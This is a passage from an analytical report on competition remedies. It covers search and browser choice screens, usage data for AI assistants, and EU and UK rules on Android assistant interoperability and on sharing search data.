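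The CMA now wants Google to repeat the choice screen every year. DuckDuckGo complained in October that the plan would still miss 30 million Android phones (Rijo, 2026, *DuckDuckGo says UK choice screen plan leaves 30 million Android phones out*), which is more than half of the 40 to 50 million Android devices that Google counted in the UK in 2025. The screen also has limited space. If 25 services qualified, the five most popular would always appear and the other 20 would share seven places, so each of the 20 would appear on only 35% of screens.

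### Firefox's gains and the wider browser market

The browser choice screens of March 2024 led smaller browser companies to announce growth. In 2025 Mozilla said that daily use of Firefox on iPhones had nearly doubled in Germany and risen by 111% in France since Apple began showing its screen. Heise's *Forced browser selection* pointed out that Mozilla had given no absolute numbers. Opera also reported more downloads, but Vasquez Duque notes that, oddly, the increases Opera and Firefox reported began before March 2024.

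Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports that people selected Firefox more than six million times on the EU's choice screens in a little over two years. It also reports that retention is five times higher among people who picked Firefox this way, but doesn't give the underlying rates. It mentions "huge growth" at other small browsers.

Daily use is a better measure than downloads or selections because it leaves out people who try a browser once and drop it. Akesson and colleagues had Mozilla's records of how many copies of Firefox ran each day from 2022 to 2025. They compared the 27 EU countries with 43 others, using the same basic method as Decarolis and colleagues. In their April 2026 version, they estimated the long-run gain at 113% on Apple's devices and 12% on Android. A November revision, retitled *Active Choice Interventions at Scale* (2026), changed these estimates to 91%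 and 13%, as Nordqvist reported in *Browser choice screens lifted Firefox usage in Europe, researchers find* (2026).

The timing makes it likely that Apple's screen caused most of the gain on its devices. The monthly estimates in the April version are 12% for the first month, 43% for the second, and between 54% and 60% for the third through the tenth. Around the tenth month, Apple released a software update that showed the screen again to people who still had Safari as their default. The update also removed a "Not Now" button that had let people put off the choice. By the 13th month, the estimated gain was 98%. On Android, where most people see the screen only when they get a new phone, the effect started near zero and grew slowly.

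Apple's *About the browser choice screen in the EU* says the screen appears the first time someone opens Safari on a device with the required software. In the browser experiment described earlier, the preset browser did better when people saw the screen at that point than during set-up. So Apple's timing was probably not the best for rivals, but it let the screen reach people who weren't buying a new phone.

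Android and iOS also differ in where they place the new browser on the home screen. After someone picks another browser on Android, Chrome usually keeps its place in the row of icons at the bottom. Google changed this only for new Pixel phones, from March 2026. Since the 2024 software update, Apple has put a newly downloaded browser in Safari's place in that row. Akesson and colleagues can't separate the effects of these features, but they estimate that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among people who saw the Android choice screen. That range depends on a survey of when people planned to buy a phone and on guesses about how many Samsung phones showed the screen.

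Firefox also started with far fewer users on Apple's devices, so the same number of new users is a larger percentage gain there. Over the four years, it averaged about 870,000 daily users in the EU on Apple's mobile devices and 3.9 million on Android. Either version of the study implies very roughly one million extra daily users across both systems, in a population of about 450 million.

That is far fewer than the six million selections Mozilla reports. Some of those who picked Firefox would have used it anyway, some don't open it every day, and others have presumably gone back to their old browser. The smaller number is still a large gain for Mozilla. Two of the seven researchers work for Mozilla, although Mozilla calls the researchers independent in its post. Mozilla also supplied the data and had paid for an earlier project by four of the others.

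Vasquez Duque estimated the effect on the whole market, using StatCounter's figures up to early 2025 and a comparison group of high-income countries outside the EU.

| Product | Change in EU market share after March 2024 |
|---|---|
| Google Search on phones | −0.56 points |
| Chrome | −1.80 points |
| Firefox and Opera | Gains of less than 0.5 points |
| Ecosia (search) | A gain of less than 0.01 points |

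These results are consistent with Firefox's growth, because a browser with a tiny share can double its use and still gain less than half a percentage point. They also end too early to include most of what Firefox gained after Apple's second choice screen.

The estimate for Chrome is harder to interpret. The loss was greatest in June 2024, three months after the rules took effect, and had begun to shrink by early 2025. The delay could reflect the time new phones took to reach buyers, or something unrelated to the choice screens. Chrome is also the default on most Android phones but an alternative to Safari on iPhones, so it may have gained some users through Apple's screen and lost others through Google's.

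ICLE describes the effects of earlier choice screens as modest and short-lived. The changes in market share were modest, but Firefox's gain was still growing more than a year after the screens appeared.

Results from Japan should help show how much of the weak effect on Android came from the screens reaching too few phones, because Google's screens there cover existing phones as well as new ones. Japan also has a better-known alternative search engine, Yahoo. Its share there was above 10% in 2017, so Vasquez Duque excluded the country from the comparison group. If Decarolis and colleagues are right about familiar rivals, Google should lose more searches in Japan than it did in Europe.

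### Whether switching is the right measure

So far, a remedy has counted as effective if it lowered the leading product's share. The CMA's *Consultation* argues that this measure can mislead, because a choice screen is supposed to help people find the provider that suits them, which may be the one they already have. The CMA intends to judge its own screen by whether people know about the alternatives and engage with the choice. Vasquez Duque thinks most people who pick Google on a screen really prefer it, and sees little reason for them to switch to a product they consider inferior.

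However, people can consider a product inferior without having used it, and those who pick Google on a choice screen do so deliberately but often know little about the alternatives. When Allcott and colleagues simply asked Google users to choose a search engine, almost none switched to Bing, but a third of those who had been paid to use Bing for two weeks decided to keep it.

Their experiment also partly supports Vasquez Duque's view, because two-thirds of the people who tried Bing went back to Google. Google would keep a large majority even if everyone knew its rivals well. The evidence suggests that mistaken beliefs increase Google's share, but not that most of its users are mistaken.

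Choice screens can raise awareness and engagement more easily than they can get people to switch. A screen could teach everyone the names of five search engines and still leave everyone using Google. People might be more confident in their choice, but a regulator that wanted them to depend less on one company would not have achieved its goal. Measured use is still the right test of whether remedies change what people use.

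A choice screen can still be worthwhile for users if only a few of them switch. The CMA assumes that people would take 25 seconds to read its proposed screen and the information before it, and values that time at about 14p per person. It uses the experiment by Allcott and colleagues to value using a preferred search engine at £149 a year. On those numbers, the benefits would outweigh the time spent if one viewer in a thousand found a search engine they liked that much more.

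The £149 figure is probably too high, because it comes from a small group of people who already used Bing in Microsoft's Edge browser. As the CMA acknowledges, people who switch because of a screen are likely to have weaker preferences. But if 1% of viewers switched, which is about the rate in past studies, each would need to gain only £14 a year to make up for the value of the time viewers spend on the screen. ICLE is right that repeated screens waste the time of people with settled preferences, but the waste is small.

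A choice screen might also benefit people who never switch, by making the leading company work harder to keep them. The CMA cites evidence from the American search case that Google responded to the 2020 screens with extra spending, called "Go Big in Europe", to keep Google "top of mind". If the money improved the product, Google's users gained something that market shares don't measure, but spending it on advertising would have done little for them and may have reduced the number who tried a rival.

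In January 2026 the CMA proposed a "test-drive" button that would let people try a search engine briefly before confirming their choice. Its updated plan, from September, would also allow AI assistants onto the choice screen (CMA, 2026). A trial addresses mistaken beliefs more directly than a list of names does. But Allcott and colleagues had to pay people to try Bing, and without payment, the people who press the button will mostly be those who were already curious.

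## What usage data show about assistants that come built in

Hardly anyone has seen a choice screen for AI assistants yet, so current figures mostly show how people behave without one. Google, Microsoft and Meta have each given an assistant to hundreds of millions of people who never asked for it. ChatGPT is still ahead of all three, even though most of its users had to find it themselves. Its lead over Gemini is less than two to one by some counts and more than eight to one by others.

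### The size of each assistant

Sensor Tower, which tracks apps and websites, estimated that 1.1 billion people used ChatGPT in May 2026, 662 million used Gemini and 245 million used Anthropic's Claude, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* gives Similarweb's figures for the assistants' shares of website visits in spring 2026. The most recent estimate, for September 2026, is from the marketing agency Graphite, which combined website visits and mobile app sessions for six assistants, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

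In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants which one they used for each of six kinds of task. A person's main assistant is the one they use for most of those tasks.

| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, web and apps | May 2026 | 46% | 28% | 10% | – |
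| Website visits | Spring 2026 | 54% | 27% | 8% | under 2% |
| Main assistant of American users | June 2026 | 58% | 25% | 7% | 4% |
| Web and app sessions | September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | not counted |

### Why the measures disagree

The percentages in the first row equal each assistant's users divided by the sum of all assistants' users, so a person who uses three assistants seems to be counted three times. Suppose 100 people use only ChatGPT, and then 50 of them start opening Gemini once a month. ChatGPT's share drops from 100% to 67%, even though all 100 people still use it as much as before.

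Monthly user counts also don't show how much each person uses an assistant. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 2.5 times as many monthly users on phones as Gemini in August 2026. In September it had more than eight times as many sessions. If both figures are right, the average ChatGPT user opens it at least roughly three times as often as the average Gemini user opens Gemini. Epoch AI found a smaller gap in time spent. In November 2025, ChatGPT users spent 17 minutes a day in the app, while Gemini users spent 11, up from about five in March.

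Session counts are also hard to compare between websites and apps. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* explains that a website visit lasts until the visitor has been inactive for 30 minutes, while the app figures count each period of actual use. Opening an app four times in 20 minutes may therefore count as four sessions, while doing the same on a website would count as one visit. This probably favours ChatGPT, which gets 83% of its use through mobile apps. Graphite could check Similarweb's website data against other records but had no way to check the app data.

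The bigger problem for built-in assistants is that trackers mostly cover an assistant's own app and website, so they can miss requests to Gemini in Gmail, Copilot in Word or Meta AI in WhatsApp. Graphite leaves out Copilot and Meta AI altogether.

The companies can see all of this use, but they choose what to publish. Google has announced a billion monthly users for the Gemini app. Yet *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA aux sites* (Loupia, 2026) reports that ChatGPT sent 95% of the people who reached websites from AI assistants in August 2026, while Gemini sent less than 3%. This comparison understates Gemini's use a little, because some requests, such as setting a timer, give users no link to follow. OpenAI publishes weekly users, a stricter measure than monthly users, and last reported 900 million in February 2026, according to The American Bazaar.

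A company can also raise its subscriber count without customers choosing its assistant. Google moved people with older paid plans onto its AI plan, which Moore says inflated Gemini's subscriber count. Even so, Claude passed Gemini in the number of paying American consumers earlier in 2026.

Surveys can cover every access point, but the results depend on who answers. In Zou's survey, 25% of ChatGPT's users paid for it themselves, or about 21% of everyone surveyed. Moore reports that nearly half of American consumers use AI, and that 4.5% had a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August, which implies roughly one user in ten. Zou recruited through Prolific, the online panel that Allcott and colleagues used for their Bing experiment, and these respondents look about twice as likely to pay as ordinary users. People who care less about assistants may rely more on whatever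 came with their phones, so the survey could understate how much built-in assistants are worth to their makers. Zou works for Profound, which sells marketing software for AI search.

ChatGPT's share has fallen on all three measures. Its share of website visits fell from about 76% to 53% in a year, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). On phones, its share fell from 69% in January 2025 to 45% a year later, according to figures from the tracker Apptopia in Fortune (2026). Graphite's figure fell from 89% in late 2025 to 81%, though the later count includes one more assistant. But ChatGPT's sessions were roughly flat from July 2025 to June 2026 and then began to rise, so it lost share mainly because its rivals grew.

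### Many users, few who rely on it

None of these figures comes from an experiment. A company that builds an assistant into its products usually improves and advertises it at the same time, so the data can show that placement and use are correlated, but not that one caused the other. Zou's survey at least separates people who use an assistant occasionally from people who depend on it.

| Assistant | Built into | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Main assistant for, per 100 users |
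|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Little | 86% | 58% | 68 |
| Gemini | Android, Chrome, Gmail | 77% | 25% | 33 |
| Copilot | Windows, Microsoft 365 | 35% | 4.1% | 12 |
| Claude | Little | 34% | 7.0% | 21 |
| Meta AI | WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook | 21% | 0.6% | 3 |
| Grok | X | 20% | 1.8% | 9 |
| Perplexity | Some phones | 10% | 0.5% | 5 |
| DeepSeek | Little | 10% | 0.6% | 6 |

The last column shows the share of people who rely mainly on an assistant divided by the share who used it at all. ChatGPT is the main assistant for about two-thirds of its users, Gemini for a third, and Meta AI for one in 33. Building an assistant in seems to get people to use it occasionally, but is much less effective at getting them to rely on it.

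DeepSeek and Perplexity also have low shares, although people mostly seek them out, so being built in isn't the only reason for a low figure. The shares for the three smallest assistants are too close to rank from the survey. The difference between Copilot and Claude is more reliable, as is the much larger one between Gemini and ChatGPT.

### Gemini as it replaces Google Assistant

Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on Android phones in September 2026. Graphite estimates that Gemini still had less than 10% of sessions that month, although its figures should have jumped if placement alone produced heavy use. However, the replacement had only just begun, and the trackers may not count spoken requests as sessions, so the effect could be larger than the estimate suggests.

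Gemini's share of website visits had already risen from 7% to 27% in the year to spring 2026. Its share of daily app users in the United States rose from 13% to 25% in six months, according to Apptopia data in EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. Google was putting Gemini on more phones during this period, which may explain some of the app's growth.

Being the default assistant on Android phones can't easily explain Gemini's growth on the web, because holding down a phone's side button doesn't open Gemini's website. In Moore's figures for August 2026, ChatGPT had about twice Gemini's visits on the web and 2.5 times its monthly users on phones. If the button and the wake word were Gemini's main source of users, it should have done better against ChatGPT on phones than on the web, but it did slightly worse. The comparison is rough, because it sets visits against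 users and includes iPhones, where Gemini is not the default. It only suggests that a better product, or Google's promotion of it, explains much of the rise.

Other details in Zou's survey look more like the effect of a default. People who mainly use Gemini are 42 on average, compared with 38 for ChatGPT and 33 for Claude. They are also the least likely to use different assistants for different tasks. Yet they rated the difficulty of switching only 2.9 out of five as a reason for staying. Inattention would explain why they rarely look elsewhere when they could easily leave, but they might also just be satisfied.

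Zou weighted the survey results to match the age and education of American assistant users. Weighting them to match all American adults instead raised Gemini's share from 25% to 31% and lowered ChatGPT's from 58% to 52%. The second method gives more weight to groups that have been slower to take up AI. If more people in these groups start using assistants, Gemini may gain from already being on their phones, much as Internet Explorer gained from newcomers to the web in the 1990s.

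### Copilot in Windows and Microsoft 365

Copilot and Claude are useful to compare because, in Zou's survey, 79% of people had heard of each and about 35% had used each in the past month. Microsoft could promote Copilot through Windows and its office software, while Anthropic had nothing comparable. Yet more people relied mainly on Claude (7.0%) than on Copilot (4.1%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

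Copilot's share of work tasks is roughly twice its share of personal ones, such as asking for advice. Employers' choices probably explain much of this difference. About 20% of Copilot users have a plan paid for by their employer or school and 8% pay for their own, compared with 7% and 25% of ChatGPT users. An employer can pick one assistant and block the rest, which gives employees less freedom than any phone default does. A choice screen on an employee's home computer wouldn't change which assistants they can use at work.

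In Apptopia's US figures, Copilot's share of daily app users stayed at about 10%, while Gemini's rose from 13% to 25%. Both assistants came built into a large company's products, so placement can't explain why only Gemini's share grew.

Microsoft also added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 plans in January 2025 and raised their prices (Corbeels, 2026, *CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Pricing Disclosure*). *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that the CMA is investigating whether Microsoft misled customers by obscuring Classic, a cheaper plan without Copilot. Australia's competition regulator had already sued Microsoft over similar conduct in October 2025. It alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers they could accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel, and showed the Classic plan only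 to those who started to cancel.

The Classic plan resembles Windows XP N, the edition without Media Player that almost nobody bought, except that customers pay less for the plan without Copilot. If Microsoft had offered both plans side by side, the share of people who paid more to keep Copilot would have been good evidence of how many wanted it. If the Australian allegation is right, most subscribers never made that choice, and the number who have Copilot in their plan is weak evidence of demand.

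### Meta AI in WhatsApp and Instagram

Meta AI has the widest gap between the company's user count and the use people report. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users across Meta's apps. In Zou's survey a year later, a fifth of American assistant users had used it in the past month, and fewer than one in a hundred relied on it more than any other assistant.

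Meta's user count and the survey could both be accurate. A person who taps Meta AI in WhatsApp once a month, perhaps while looking for an old message, counts as a monthly user but may not remember it when surveyed. Many of Meta's users also live outside the United States, in countries where WhatsApp is more popular. But someone who depended on the assistant would presumably remember using it, and the survey found hardly any such people.

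Monthly US users of Meta AI's separate app grew by 435% between June 2025 and May 2026, compared with 349% for Claude, according to Similarweb figures cited by Salience. The app may have started with few users, and Meta can advertise it to everyone on Instagram. But Meta AI was already built into WhatsApp and Instagram at the start of that period, so its placement there doesn't explain the sudden growth.

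### ChatGPT and others that people seek out

ChatGPT began as a website in November 2022 and launched as an iPhone app in May 2023. People downloaded the app 1.9 billion times in the year to September 2025, more than any other app, according to Epoch AI. By May 2026 it had reached a billion monthly users in about three years, faster than any previous mobile app, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026).

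ChatGPT's one important built-in placement came in December 2024, when Apple let Siri, the iPhone's own assistant, pass questions to it if the user agreed. That was too late to explain most of ChatGPT's rise, since it had about 400 million weekly users by early 2025. The trackers probably miss requests made through Siri, because these happen inside Apple's software. The 1.9 billion downloads suggest that many people preferred the app.

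ChatGPT's success shows that a product can win a market without being the default, but it may not be a good guide to how later rivals will do. Gemini's website, then called Bard, opened four months after ChatGPT's, and its mobile app came out nine months after ChatGPT's first app. Many people had formed a habit of using ChatGPT before there was a well-known alternative.

Claude is a harder test of whether an assistant can gain users without being built in, because it entered the market late and no big phone maker made it the assistant that opens from the phone's button. It was too small to appear in Moore's first ranking in September 2023. By spring 2026 it had nearly 8% of website visits, up from 1.4% a year earlier. People used it especially for programming, where they can quickly see whether an answer works.

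Perplexity comes on Motorola phones and the Galaxy S26, but its share of daily app users in the United States fell below 2%, according to Apptopia. Neither arrangement made it the default assistant, so the decline doesn't show how being the assistant that the side button opens would have affected its use.

If many people use built-in assistants only occasionally, a remedy that took Gemini off the side button might reduce its monthly users far more than the work people do with it. A regulator that judged the remedy by monthly users would then overestimate its effect.

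### How many assistants people use

The average respondent in Zou's survey had used 2.9 assistants in the past month (the usage figures for each assistant add up to 292%). *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a smaller survey of people who were mostly familiar with technology, found an average of 2.8. At least 63% of Zou's respondents had used both ChatGPT and Gemini, because 86% had used one and 77% the other.

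About four in five people had tried a second assistant, but only 43% had different first choices for different tasks. The average person named about 1.6 assistants.

Trackers find less overlap than the two surveys. Apptopia data reported in Fortune show that 20% of AI users use more than one app. Figures published by The Decoder in early 2026 show that about 20% of people who visit ChatGPT's website in a given week also use Gemini that week. People have less time to use both assistants in a week than in a month, and a count of apps misses someone who uses ChatGPT on their phone and Gemini in their browser. Both surveys probably also overrepresent the heaviest AI users.

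People who use several assistants tend to divide work among them. Claude is the first choice for 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%, although only 7% of people use it as their main assistant. In the interviews for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), one person planned a piece of writing with ChatGPT, then used Claude to polish the style of the draft. Another asked Gemini for evidence to support an answer from ChatGPT, then had ChatGPT check that evidence.

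Some people who use several assistants may be on their way to leaving one. Among the 45 Claude users with complete answers in *Beyond Benchmarks*, those who used more assistants were less satisfied with Claude, so they could still have been looking for something better. Fourteen of the 45 had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 of them from ChatGPT. The group is too small to show much about how often people switch in general, but it does show that some leave the market leader without a regulator prompting them.

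Many people also stop using an assistant soon after starting. Apptopia put the churn rate, the share of users who drop an app over a given period, at 36% for both Claude and Grok, and only one rival had a lower rate. Some of the people who left may have continued with another assistant they were already using. A choice screen could therefore lead to many downloads but much less lasting use, as happened with browsers.

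Most assistant users could therefore judge both ChatGPT and Gemini from experience if a choice screen listed them. Perplexity would be at a disadvantage, because more than half of the people in Zou's survey had never heard of it.

Smaller assistants might gain more from a trial. Of the people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% placed it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. That gap of 35 points was larger than ChatGPT's, which was 24. Using Claude may raise people's opinion of it, as two weeks with Bing did for some Google users. Alternatively, people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

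### Memory, connected accounts and agents

Stored memory can discourage people from switching assistants. One person interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* kept using Gemini for hobbies because its memory included their passion for birds. Teaching Claude the same things might take a whole day, which the interviewee called "just too annoying".

The effort of switching assistants matters most when the benefit is small. Suppose a new assistant would save someone two minutes a day, but giving it the information the old one has stored takes three hours. It would take 90 days to make up that time. Many people would not bother, even if they knew the new assistant was better. Changing search engines, by contrast, takes almost no effort.

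There is little evidence on how many people feel this way. Zou assumes that stored history makes switching harder but did not measure its effect. Gemini's users rated switching costs at 2.9 out of five, the lowest rating among the assistants compared and close to the middle of the scale. This suggests that people notice these costs but that the costs don't prevent them from switching.

ChatGPT's record also fits the view that switching assistants is moderately hard. It had the most users with a long history to lose, yet its share fell by more than 20 points in a year. Its total use held steady, so most of those users may have stayed while new users and new kinds of task went to its rivals. Stored memory could explain this pattern if, as Hagiu and Wright's work suggests, it keeps existing customers but doesn't attract new ones.

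Using several assistants only partly weakens the effect of memory. A person can use Gemini for hobbies and Claude for programming, so that each stores information about a different part of their life. Moving one task is then easier because less history goes with it, but neither assistant has information about all of that person's life.

Connected accounts probably make switching even harder. An assistant that carries out tasks for its user, known as an agent, may need access to email, a calendar and a means of payment. Changing agents means granting those permissions again and checking that the new one handles them properly. More than 80% of the people in Zou's survey were concerned about how companies use their conversations, so some may hesitate to give a second company the same access. Moore notes that free personal agents that don't require technical skill have only recently appeared.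 It is too early to know whether people will stay with the first one they connect, or whether the company that controls the phone will be more likely to get that first connection.

### The preselected model inside an assistant

Defaults also affect which models people use within an assistant. Until August 2025, ChatGPT's paying users chose from a menu of models, including slower reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. With the release of GPT-5, ChatGPT began to select automatically when to use a reasoning model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of Plus subscribers who used a reasoning model on a given day then rose from 7% to 24%, and the share of free users from under 1% to 7%.

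On a typical day, 93% of these subscribers didn't use the reasoning models, though they were paying for access to better models. Some had no question that needed one, and others may not have wanted to wait. But the share using reasoning models more than tripled when people no longer had to choose. OpenAI also raised its limits on reasoning around that time, which could explain part of the increase. Even so, the increase was large enough that many subscribers had probably kept the preselected model without thinking about it, or without knowing what the other names on the menu meant.

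A few people choose carefully which model or mode to use. One person in *One Is Not Enough* switched Gemini to its "Thinking" mode for questions that needed careful logic and used faster modes for the rest. Most people seem to leave that choice to the company, so a rule requiring every assistant to offer models from several developers would change little if the company could still preselect its own.

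## The rules regulators have written for assistants, and the effects they expect

ChatGPT leads the assistant market, but it depends on other companies that control phones and messaging apps. Google decides what a rival assistant can do on Android, and Meta decides whether one may operate inside WhatsApp. In response, the European Commission has ordered Google to open Android's functions to rivals, the CMA wants to put assistants on Google's choice screens for search, and an American court has limited the contracts that put Gemini on phones.

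### Equal access to Android

About 60% of Europe's mobile users have an Android device. Rival assistants can answer questions on these devices, but they can do much less with the device itself than Gemini can. According to the European Commission, Google reserves a tool called Computer Control for its own services. The tool opens an app in a separate virtual window and operates it as a person would, so Gemini can order the shopping while the owner does something else. Google's services can also search the data that apps store on the phone from one place, while a rival has to collect it app by app. They can also make suggestions without being asked, such as showing a flight number when the owner's partner asks about it in a message.

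The Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 requires Google to open such functions to other companies. Someone who installs ChatGPT should then be able to wake it by voice with the screen off, and have it read a shopping list in one app and order the items in another. Google must also let rival assistants perform tasks in Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. The device's owner must consent to each kind of access.

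Google may not require a rival to be the phone's default assistant to get this access. Until now, much of the value of being Android's default assistant has come from what that position allowed the assistant to do. Under the order, a person could keep Gemini as the default and still ask ChatGPT to send a message or book a taxi.

The order doesn't prompt anyone to reconsider their assistant, so it will probably do little for small companies such as Perplexity. ChatGPT may gain more, because many people already use its app and might well move some quick, hands-free requests to it once the phone allows that.

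The European Commission expects users to have more choice but doesn't estimate how many will switch. In *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, hopes "to see emerging alternatives to Google Search and Google's AI services". That could describe one popular rival or ten obscure ones, so it will be hard to tell later whether the order worked.

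The Commission did not order a choice screen for assistants. The Digital Markets Act requires one only for search engines, browsers and virtual assistants that the Commission has designated. Google's designated services include Search, Chrome and Android, but no assistant. The Commission would have to designate Gemini before it could require a choice screen under that rule.

### When the changes arrive

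Sources give different deadlines for Google to open voice activation to rival assistants, mostly because the Commission's timetable has two stages. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) says Google must do so within 12 months of the July decision. *Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), a legal commentary, gives August 2028 for wake words.

| Deadline | What Google must do |
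|---|---|
| January 2027 | Start sharing search data |
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms for certifying rival assistants |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Open the Android functions, including voice activation, in Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, in Android 19 |

For the first year, an owner may have to choose which assistant the phone listens for. Someone who says "Hey Google" in the car every day might not give that up for a rival they want only occasionally. The 2028 change removes the need to choose, so it could affect use more than the first stage does.

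The changes come with new versions of Android, which older phones often don't get. Google also doesn't have to provide voice activation on phones that lack the necessary chip. So although the order formally covers all of Android, the changes will probably take several years to reach most phones in use.

### Security, and who certifies the assistants

An assistant that can read the screen and act in other apps can do damage there if it makes a mistake or if its developer is careless or dishonest. Google raised this objection as soon as the Commission opened the case. Clare Kelly, a competition lawyer at the company, said that Android was already "open by design" and that further rules would compromise privacy, security and innovation (Kar-Gupta, Foo and Van Campenhout, 2026, *EU starts proceedings to assist Google in complying with tech rules*).

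Apple (2026) objected to the draft rules more specifically, warning that voice activation could record people by accident and that access to apps' data and control over apps and settings carried further risks. Apple has an interest in opposing the rules, because the same article of the law applies to iPhones and the Commission has already used it against the company. But its warning about accidental recording is plausible, because a phone that listens for a wake word will sometimes mistake other speech for it, and would do so more often if it listened for three.

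The Commission relies partly on users' consent and existing EU privacy and cybersecurity law. It also lets Google demand certification before an assistant can use five of the more sensitive functions, including operating other apps, changing the phone's settings and searching the data that apps store. Waking an assistant by voice or with the home button requires no certificate, so certification doesn't address Apple's worry about accidental recording.

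Google and independent bodies will handle certification and must decide on each application within four weeks. A company that applies on 1 May 2027 should have a decision about two months before the functions open.

*Keeping the Gate* argues that this arrangement gives Google too much control over its competitors. The five functions are almost exactly the ones a rival needs to match Gemini. Google approves the certifying bodies, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm. Some criteria are vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the dangers of software that acts on its own, and no simple test can show whether it is.

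The Commission was stricter in its earlier decision on Apple, which held that a platform could not decide for itself which companies deserved access. The commentary's most likely explanation for the change is that the Commission sees assistants that act on a person's behalf as riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case. That distinction seems fair, since a faulty assistant, unlike faulty headphones, could send emails in someone's name. Someone needs to check such assistants, but Google benefits whenever a rival fails the check. A certifier that Google had no part in choosing would avoid this conflict of interest.

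The final decision also makes Google's progress harder for outsiders to follow. The April draft would have required public versions of all Google's progress reports, including monthly ones. Now Google must supply a publishable version of only the final report on each function, unless the Commission asks for more. The draft also required specific programming interfaces for some functions, which rivals could have tested directly. The final text often requires only a result. *Keeping the Gate* expects both changes to leave more of the checking to the Commission. That is a real weakness, because Microsoft's browser choice screen was missing from some computers for 14 months before the Commission acted.

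Google could also comply by removing a function from Gemini, since equal access requires only that rivals get what Google's services get. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026), a commentary written before the final decision, called this the easiest way for Google to comply and noted that Apple was leaving its new Siri AI out of the EU version of iOS 27. Google would lose a lot by withholding Gemini from 60% of Europe's phones, so it seems more likely to withhold only particular functions. That would narrow Gemini's advantage without giving anyone a better assistant.

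### Search data for chatbots

The second July decision concerns data from Google Search. Many chatbots look things up on the web before they answer, a step called grounding, and data on what people searched for and clicked could help them find better pages. Google had already offered rivals some data, but hardly any company took up the offer. It excluded chatbots, and the European Commission found that Google's method removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries.

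The new rules give chatbots that search the web access to the queries people typed, the results they saw, the order of those results and what people did next. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that the data come as daily records, with locations at the level of the EU's small statistical regions.

Google first has to anonymise the data. It removes names, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can easily link one person's queries together. It then deletes queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as a full name or a street address. Finally, it generalises or deletes records until every user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, language and type of device. For 95% of users, the group has at least 29,000 people.

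Companies must pass an independent audit before they receive any data, and another every year. They need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and either two years of business there or, if they are younger, more than €50 million in investment. They may not use the data to train general-purpose AI models, so OpenAI could use it to improve ChatGPT's web search but not to train its next model.

The Commission calls the lack of search data a major barrier for rivals. Sharing Google's data would probably change little for Bing, however. Allcott and colleagues estimated that Google's market share would stay about the same even if Bing had all of Google's data, and the shared data will be less complete.

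A much smaller search service could gain more. In the same study, each doubling of data added about half a percentage point to Bing's rate of clicks on the top result. A service with a hundredth of Google's data is between six and seven doublings behind, so it might gain about three points. This estimate goes well beyond the range the researchers measured for Bing, and the gain still wouldn't make the service well known.

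*Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures for Google Search* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, objects that sharing data would let rivals profit from Google's work and discourage innovation. The final rules limit this. The data must be at least seven days old, each company can receive them for at most five years, and no company may use them to copy Google's results systematically. Google also keeps its algorithms and recovers the extra costs of sharing, plus a return on the capital required. Since data seem to add little to the quality of results, sharing them probably does little to discourage innovation.

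Google challenged both decisions at the EU's General Court in September 2026. Its senior competition director, Oliver Bethell, said that people ask Google about illness and relationships, and sharing such queries without adequate safeguards could do "irreversible harm" to their privacy. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports Google's further complaint that users have not consented. The Commission's method should remove many of the most revealing queries, but a common question about an illness could stay in the data without the asker's identity.

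Google also asked the court to suspend the data order while the case continues. A spokesperson cited the risk of serious harm to users' privacy and mentioned only the article on search data, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). A challenge in the EU courts doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so Google has to keep preparing the Android changes. Google may be treating the data order as more urgent simply because data sharing starts seven months before the Android changes.

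### Assistants on the British choice screen

In June 2025 the CMA (2025) said that choice screens for search might include AI assistants, and in September 2026 it proposed including them. Under the updated plan, people would choose a search service when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome, and Google would ask them again every year. An assistant could appear on the screen if it met technical and security requirements.

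Allowing assistants on the choice screen could matter more than any other change to it. Google's earlier screens in Europe failed largely because they offered no alternative that many people knew and wanted, and ChatGPT is better known than any of the search engines on those screens. But people may not want an assistant to handle what they type into the address bar. Someone who types "bbc news" there wants a link, and an assistant may be a slower way to get one. No experiment has tested how people choose between a search engine and an assistant on the same list.

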